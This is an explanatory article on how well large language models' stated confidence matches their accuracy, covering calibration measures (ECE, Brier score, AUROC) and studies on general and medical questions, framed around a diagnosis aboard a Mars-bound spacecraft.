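# Can the confidence that language models state be trusted in rare, high-stakes situations?

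## What stated confidence is and how it is checked

When a user asks a large language model how sure it is of an answer, it replies with a number ("90%") or a phrase ("very likely"). This reply is the model's *stated confidence*, which research papers often call verbalised confidence. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Glenn Brier published one of the standard measures of calibration in a meteorology journal in 1950, as a way to check weather forecasts.

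Suppose a crew member on a spacecraft bound for Mars, out of contact with Earth, has severe pain in the lower right abdomen. The crew medical officer, who may not be a physician, enters the symptoms, temperature and ultrasound findings into an onboard language model, which outputs "acute appendicitis, 90% sure". A kidney stone would require different treatment, and the drugs on board are limited.

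For the 90% to be useful, about nine in ten of the diagnoses the model gives at 90% confidence would have to be right. The model would also have to state a lower figure when the findings pointed less clearly to appendicitis, because the officer cannot use a number that never changes to decide when to look again. Both conditions would have to hold for abdominal pain in weightlessness, in a small and unusually healthy crew, as well as for the exam questions used to test the model.

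### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers get a model's stated confidence simply by asking for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 commercial models, ends each question with an instruction to return an answer letter and a probability from 0 to 100. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked for a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions and rescaled the figures when they did not add up to 1. When a model states its confidence in words, somebody has to decide what number a phrase such as "likely" stands for. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) took its conversions from a survey of 123 people.

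*Token confidence* comes from inside the model. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, multiply together the probabilities of an answer's $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the $t$-th token after reading the question and the tokens before it:

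$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

This product shrinks with every added token, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a product of 0.68 and a length-adjusted score of 0.88. On a multiple-choice question, the score is just the probability of the answer's letter (A, B, C or D).

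Token confidence measures the probability of a specific wording, so a model divides its probability among different ways of giving the same diagnosis, such as "appendicitis", "acute appendicitis" and "an inflamed appendix". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave this as their reason for turning to stated confidence in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They noted that a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, whereas a token probability is about a string. Kim and Kang (2026) showed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. This is one reason studies disagree over whether stated or token confidence is the better guide.

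A third source is *sampling agreement*. The user puts the same question to the model $M$ times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answer comes back the same. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write it as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer under examination, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the $i$-th repeat, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not. Four repeats out of five that match the original diagnosis give 0.8. For free-form answers somebody has to decide which ones agree in meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question and, outside mathematics, used a second language model to group them. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for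 Large Language Models*, written for the maritime, energy and other safety-critical industries, adds a warning: sampling measures how consistent a model is, which is a different thing from whether its knowledge is reliable. A model that has absorbed a mistaken textbook may repeat the mistake fifty times out of fifty.

Not every user can get all three measures. Stated confidence and sampling agreement work with any model that accepts a prompt, though sampling agreement takes several calls per question. Token probabilities are often unavailable for leading commercial models, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note. Tian and colleagues already had to estimate them from ten repeated answers in 2023, because many providers did not offer the real ones. A person using an ordinary chat window can therefore ask for a stated number, or repeat the question and compare the answers. A crew that ran an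 open-weight model on its own computers could also read the token probabilities, if somebody had built software to display them.

### Why training does not tie the stated number to accuracy

In the first stage of training, the penalty for each token of real text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. This pushes the model towards calibrated token probabilities. Suppose that, on a set of two-option questions, a model puts 0.7 on its favoured answer and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is $-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$. If it put 0.6 on those answers instead, the penalty would fall to about 0.673. This improvement is simple enough that training should find it.

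Nakkiran and colleagues formalized this intuition by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers with the same meaning exactly when no simple reweighting of those groups would lower its penalty. They also argue, partly by proof and partly by conjecture, that a model fresh from the first stage of training (a *base model*) should have calibrated sampling agreement whenever it can predict, before the first word, how its answers would be spread over the possible meanings. More than 650 experiments supported their predictions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated. Many models were overconfident after *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and please raters. Step-by-step working also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, as the theory predicts it can, because a model usually cannot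 predict its final answer before working through the problem.

None of this applies to the stated number. When the text "I am 90% sure" follows a diagnosis in the training data, the penalty depends on how well the model predicted that a human author would write "90%" there, and that figure describes the author's knowledge. A model could predict such figures perfectly and still have no tendency to state lower ones where its own answers are worse. Models and people are also weak in different areas. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at simple multiplication. The confidence figures that Xiong and colleagues collected also look like imitations of what people write, since they were mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five.

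A model may have usable information about its own reliability, and post-training that rewarded accurate confidence could connect this information to the confidence the model states. The usual incentives do not reward accurate confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense relay the observation that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Training may still happen to make the connection, so stated confidence may be informative, but this has to be measured for each model.

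### The measures

Every measure below needs two things for each answer: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and a mark $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

Stated confidence can be checked only over a collection of answers. A single diagnosis made with 90% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 90% was the correct figure.

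To check calibration, researchers sort answers into groups, or *bins*, of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A *reliability diagram* plots the result, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes such a diagram for practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4's token confidence was about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

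*Expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each of the $M$ bins $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE does not show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. To find out, researchers subtract accuracy from mean confidence over the whole set, and call a positive difference *overconfidence*.

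The *Brier score* uses no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. The score is appealing because it rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model reports $c$, the expected score is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$, which equals $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when $c = q$.

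*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so overstating every confidence by ten points does not lower it.

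A hypothetical example shows how the measures work. A model makes ten diagnoses, stating 90% confidence in four, 70% in another four and 50% in the other two. Six of the ten are correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 5 points too low |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 50 points too high |

Mean confidence is 74% and accuracy is 60%, so overconfidence is 0.14. With one bin per row, ECE is $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.18$. It is higher than the overconfidence because the 70% answers are underconfident, and ECE adds the sizes of the errors regardless of direction. If all ten answers go into a single bin, ECE drops to 0.14 even though the model hasn't changed. This sensitivity to binning is a standing criticism of ECE.

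For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and the wrong one 0.81. Each right answer at 70% contributes 0.09 and the wrong one 0.49, and the two wrong answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, which divided by the ten answers gives a score of 0.21. For AUROC, the six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 15 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher in 3, and the two tie in 6. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $(15 + 3)/24 = 0.75$.

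Now let a second model give the same ten diagnoses and attach 60% to every one.

| Measure | Varied figures | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.14 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its AUROC is no better than chance. Its Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is slightly worse than the first model's.

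A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Over 100 diagnoses, it makes 20 errors. A medical officer with time to double-check 20 diagnoses can only pick them at random, and will catch 4 errors on average. Suppose another model is also right 80 times in 100, but gives 80 diagnoses at 90% confidence (72 of them right) and 20 at 40% (8 right). It is also perfectly calibrated, but an officer who double-checks the 20 diagnoses given at 40% will catch 12 errors.

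Real models come close to stating the same confidence for every answer. Xiong and colleagues report that GPT-4, when asked to work step by step, got 93.6% of grade-school arithmetic problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent, but its confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration therefore means little unless discrimination is reported too.

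### The first studies, 2022 to 2024

The work that shaped this field used models that are now several generations old, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied base models at the AI company Anthropic. When a multiple-choice question listed its options by letter, the largest model's token confidence was well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size. The result depended on format, though, and replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. They also had the model propose an answer and then judge it true or false, using the probability of "true" as the confidence. This worked reasonably well once the prompt contained worked examples.

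In the same year, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its own answers. To their knowledge, it was the first language model to do this with calibrated figures. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 got right. On new questions that each had several correct answers, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for token confidence (lower is better). But on multiplication and division, the stated confidence did no better than a constant figure carried over from the training problems (0.155 against 0.153).

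OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses reliability diagrams to compare token confidence before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, but the post-trained model's is much further off. Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in their own post-trained model and largely corrected it with a single adjustment that flattened all the probabilities, so the problem need not be permanent. But the models people use are post-trained, and users can seldom make such an adjustment themselves.

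Tian and colleagues found that in post-trained models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the stated number was typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers, often with about half the ECE. But results varied with the type of question. When GPT-4 gave a single guess and stated its confidence, its ECE was 0.024 on general trivia and 0.350 on questions built around common misconceptions.

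Xiong and colleagues (2023, conference version 2024) found less encouraging results. Across eight sets of questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.627, and the older models did little better than chance. Measuring confidence by how well repeated answers agreed worked much better on arithmetic, where five repeats raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927. On professional law questions, this method reached only 0.656.

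Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They meant the review as an illustration, and it may have missed isolated cases. Still, a buyer who wants to know how often a current model is right when it states 90% confidence will generally have to rely on outside researchers or run the test themselves.

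### Right on average, and right for this kind of case

All these measures depend on the set of questions as well as the model. Nakkiran and colleagues make this explicit in their definition, which applies only to a stated distribution of questions. Answers given with 90% confidence may therefore be correct 90% of the time across a whole test, but not for the kind of case a user is facing.

A model's stated confidence can be much less accurate on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Kadavath and colleagues used trivia questions to train a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. On new trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.864 and its Brier score was 0.151. On a test of completing passages from stories, the AUROC fell to 0.606 and the Brier score rose to 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 50%. Training on a broader mix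 of tasks that included story completion recovered most of the lost performance, but this requires having examples of the new kind of case in advance.

Averages can hide such a failure completely. Suppose a model makes 1,000 diagnoses, all with 90% confidence. In 950 of them the patient has a common condition, and the model is right 92% of the time, or in 874 cases. In the other 50 the condition is rare, and the model is right 52% of the time, or in 26 cases. In total, 900 of the 1,000 diagnoses are right, so the ECE is zero. The fault would show only if the rare cases were scored separately, and there may be too few of them to do that. A medical officer whose crewmate had a rare condition would see "90% sure" on the screen for a diagnosis with only about an even chance of being right.

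## How well stated confidence matches accuracy on general test questions

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Five were *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Across all the questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% in their answers and got 79% right.

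This nine-point gap combines very different results. The table averages the study's figures equally across models, so its rows may not reproduce the overall 88% and 79%.

| Question set | Task | Stated | Right | ECE, reasoning models | ECE, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage | 82% | 94% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
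| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 61% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| HaluEval | Judging a ready-made answer | 69% | 52% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The models were underconfident on the two sets they found easiest and overconfident on the others. For HaluEval, the researchers gave each model a ready-made answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. About half of the answers were false. OpenAI's o3 gave an average probability of 54% across all the answers, close to the share that were right, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96%.

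On the logic puzzles, seven models averaged 37% accuracy and the other four averaged 96%. The first group's average stated confidence was 78% and the second's was 94%, so confidence differed by 16 points while accuracy differed by 59. These figures cover 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format. Across the whole study, they also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which removed some open expressions of doubt.

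### LifeEval, a test with known odds

Trivia and logic puzzles differ in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached. It also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, a model might guess that an American man who has reached 25 will die at 78, and state 35% confidence that this is within five years of the truth.

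The researchers then work out the true chance from US Social Security life tables. For a guess $k$ and a margin $r$, they add up the chances of dying at each age in the range:

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ is the chance that the person in the question survives to age $i$. In the example, $p$ is the chance that the man dies between 73 and 83, which is the confidence the model should have stated. With LifeEval, researchers can therefore check the confidence in a single answer, which they can't do with ordinary questions.

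It also defines difficulty without relying on anyone's opinion. The researchers find the guess with the best chance of success, and the question's difficulty is 1 minus that chance. A question with a 20-year margin is easy if the man has already reached 80, while one with a one-year margin is very hard if the model is told only the person's sex.

The models guessed nearly as well as possible. The best available guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models. Their stated confidence was much less accurate. They were overconfident with a one-year margin, stating 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%, and underconfident with a 20-year margin, stating 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%.

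Most of the error came from the chat models, which had a mean ECE of 0.150, compared with 0.037 for the reasoning models. The researchers also measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 0 means its confidence falls as fast as its chance of success, and a slope of 1 means its confidence doesn't fall at all. The slope averaged 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and a mean confidence of 80%, so it stated about the same confidence on hard questions as on easy ones.

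Life tables are public, and some models may have memorised them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence of memorisation in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but in only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Memorisation may explain part of the reasoning models' advantage, but it cannot explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 questions where its answers showed no sign of memorisation.

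### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the *hard-easy effect*. In an experiment in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), 87% of participants passed an easy first level, more than their forecasts implied, but the same people overestimated their chances on the two harder levels that followed. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reported the same effect in language models, whose confidence varied even less with difficulty than people's did.

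Some explanations of the effect in humans appeal to motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. Michael and colleagues prefer a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so a change in difficulty affects accuracy more than confidence. Between the hardest and easiest LifeEval margins, the true chance of success rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 46. A straight line through those two results crosses the line of perfect calibration at about 66%, with stated confidence too high below that point and too low above it.

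A model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones while being perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on each question in one half of a test and a 50% chance on each question in the other half, but cannot tell which half a question belongs to. It can do no better than state 70% every time. That figure matches its overall accuracy, but it is 20 points too low on the easy half and 20 points too high on the hard half. Training the model to be better calibrated would not remove this error, because the model lacks the information that separates the two halves.

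LifeEval questions do contain that information, since the prompt gives the margin and the age. Reasoning models mostly used it, and DeepSeek-R1's slope was only 0.053, though memorised tables probably helped. A rare emergency may give no such warning. If a rare condition has the same early symptoms as a common one, a model may treat the case as an easy example of the common condition and state high confidence.

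A rare emergency is not always hard to diagnose, since a fault that no crew has ever met may still have an obvious cause. But when an emergency is both rare and hard, the hard-easy effect makes the model's stated confidence too high, and the crew has the least experience of its own to check it against. The seven models that did badly on the logic puzzles got more than six in ten answers wrong, yet a crew that acted on any answer given with at least 75% confidence would have acted on many of their answers.

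### Harder questions and newer models

Many of these tests are now easy for leading models, so researchers need harder questions to show the effect. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. In August 2026 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each one. The model then worked on all of them until 1 September. The researchers removed problems that somebody had already solved and questions with faulty wording, which left 87.

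The model's stated confidence averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions to the 87 problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. Its confidence still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% confidence, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the stated confidence to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

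Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. A model that picks the conjectures with the highest estimated chances of success will tend to pick those it has overestimated, which is regression to the mean again. The stated figures were also forecasts of future success, whereas the confidence stated with a diagnosis is about an answer the model has already given. Even so, Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof, an error that could easily occur elsewhere.

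Models' confidence in answers they have already given shows a similar result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Scale AI, which runs the exam's leaderboard, calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. The measure resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, as of 18 February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with an error of 46, and Llama 4 Maverick got 6% right with an error of 83. Some of the measured error may come from mistakes in the official answers. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of those for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model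 that confidently gave the true answer to one of those questions would count as overconfident.

### ConfidenceBench and questions nobody could answer

ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided the problem of memorised answers by writing 200 new multiple-choice questions and keeping them private. There are 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Mathematics questions need several exact steps, and word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last category is "unknowable", with questions such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

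Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows results for the volunteer and a selection of models. The last column gives the Brier score, $q(1-q)$, that each would have received by always stating its average accuracy, $q$, as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating average accuracy |
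|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

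The bottom five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing at 25% confidence. This comparison makes some of them look worse than they are. Random guessing scores well partly because it is so predictably wrong, while it is harder to predict when a model that is right about 60% of the time will be correct. The last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was of some use, Gemini 2.5 Pro's added nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was badly misleading. Most of Flash-Lite's stated confidence levels were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly varied with them.

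Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score among the models, Gemini because it answered more questions correctly and Claude because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The human tester was less accurate than either but gained more from stated confidence than any model in the table. However, this was only one person, and the internet access makes the comparison with the models a rough one.

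On the unknowable questions, the better models stated about 25% confidence, which is appropriate for a blind guess among four options. They were right considerably more often than that, so they were underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues do not explain why. Background knowledge may have helped, since some colours are more common than others for a kiosk. The person who wrote the wrong options may also have left clues in them.

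Underconfidence of this kind is usually safer than overconfidence, and it is encouraging that the models stated low confidence when they were guessing. But the lack of information is obvious in these questions. Anyone reading the kiosk question can see that only someone who was there would know the answer. A crew's question about abdominal pain looks answerable, but the missing fact might be a condition that nobody has thought of.

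### Larger models and longer reasoning

The ConfidenceBench results give some reason to expect improvement. Brier scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6. Each Opus model also did better than the smaller Sonnet model of its generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but did not improve further at the high setting (0.121).

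Longer reasoning may improve calibration because it gives a model more chances to notice possible mistakes. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on tasks with several correct solutions and found that stated confidence was lower when reasoning was longer. As the tasks became more complex, models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident and missed more of the solutions. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that, among models that work with images, those trained to reason visually were consistently better calibrated, though current models in general were often poorly calibrated.

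Other studies find little or no benefit from extra reasoning. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value of a statistic 95% of the time. Larger models gave better estimates, but more reasoning effort had no consistent effect. For every combination of model and effort, the ranges contained the true value at most 44% of the time. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that larger reasoning budgets can cause overconfidence, because the stated confidence may reflect how fluent the preceding argument was. In the table from Michael and colleagues, reasoning models also had almost no advantage on science trivia and reading passages.

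The effect of reasoning also depends on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made token confidence less well calibrated, in one case raising its ECE from 0.047 to 0.200, but it improved the calibration of sampling agreement in all 16 comparisons. Michael and colleagues suggest that token confidence probably becomes less well calibrated because, once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", it gives the letter C a very high probability whether or not its reasoning is sound.

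Newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the most recent models in ConfidenceBench and had the worst score by a wide margin. It is also small and cheap, and size could matter a great deal to a crew that has to run its model on limited hardware. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Extra training can improve such figures, but *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) found that trained confidence tracked accuracy only on questions close to the training data.

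### What developers publish

Developers test their models for factual errors before release, but these tests seldom measure calibration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall on 41 topics. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the score is the share of correct replies minus the share of incorrect ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

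Abstention is a very coarse measure of confidence. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering gains it $p - (1-p)$ on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.5. To score well, the model only has to distinguish questions where its chance is better than even from the rest. It can therefore score highly while stating 90% confidence in answers that have a 60% chance of being right.

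OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Neither company's section on factual errors gives a calibration figure for stated confidence, and OpenAI's 2023 calibration diagrams for GPT-4 covered only the probabilities the model assigned to tokens.

### Applying an average to one kind of case

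A benchmark average can help someone choose between models or rule one out. If a model is right only half the time when it states 90% confidence on ordinary exam questions, people can reject its confidence figures for emergency use without a special trial.

A close match between average confidence and average accuracy is only weak evidence that models' confidence is accurate on each kind of question. On the true-or-false questions in BoolQ, the 11 models averaged 92% confidence and 82% accuracy. On the SAT reading passages, they averaged 82% confidence and 94% accuracy. On a benchmark drawn equally from both, they would average 87% confidence and 88% accuracy, which would hide their ten points of overconfidence on BoolQ and twelve points of underconfidence on the SAT passages.

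Scoring each question set separately reveals errors like these. It could reveal overconfidence in a rare emergency only if the test had a category resembling that emergency, and none of the general tests described here has one.

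## How well it matches accuracy on medical questions

Tests on medical questions resemble a crew's problem more closely than science trivia or logic puzzles do, and some have results broken down by specialty or by how rare the disease is. Most use multiple-choice exam questions, which are easy to mark. The few that require a diagnosis without listing options are the most relevant to a rare emergency.

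### Calibration by specialty

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. They drew the questions at random from MedMCQA, a collection of more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions at the level of medical school exams. Each model first explained and chose an answer. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the question and the answer and asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). They treated this score as a percentage chance of being right, although the prompt did not define it as one.

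| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third for accuracy and first for calibration. A hospital that chose between these models by exam score might not get the one whose stated confidence is most trustworthy. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

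Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident and least accurate.

A single ECE for all 2,000 questions would hide this, because overconfidence in one specialty can cancel underconfidence in another. With the same bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the specialties' separate ECEs. Even without cancelling, one specialty contributes only a twentieth of the answers, so if 19 specialties had an ECE of 0.06 and the last had 0.141, the average would be 0.064.

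The figures for single specialties are noisy, however. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score between about 84% and 96% on most samples of 100 questions. Chance also pushes ECE upwards, because gaps in either direction add to it. If a perfectly calibrated model's 100 answers fell into five equal bins, each with a true accuracy near 90%, its measured ECE would still average about 0.05, more than the figure for skin diseases. The 0.141 for preventive medicine is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but comparing the best and worst of 20 specialties exaggerates the difference between them. Averaging over six models doesn't remove the effect of which questions happened to be sampled, since all six answered the same ones.

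Boie and colleagues did not match the specialties for question difficulty. Preventive medicine may have come last because its questions were the hardest, since the hard-easy effect would make models more overconfident on them. The researchers also suggest that its questions may have less clear-cut answers.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Two studies from 2025 looked at discrimination in detail, using models that are now mainly of historical interest.

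*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions in five specialties. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, which brought the total to 1,965 without testing any new medical knowledge. The models had to divide 100% confidence among four options. On average, they gave their chosen answer 76.1% when it was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. The widest gaps, for GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, were between five and six points, and one small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Qwen2-7B stated 76% confidence on average and got 46% of the questions right, while GPT-4o stated 63% and got 74% right.

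Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token confidence. They asked nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, using one prompt that requested the letter of the answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Nearly all the stated confidences were above 80, including those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's stated confidence had averaged only 63% when Omar and colleagues made it divide 100% among the options. The two studies used different questions, but the way they asked for confidence probably mattered too.

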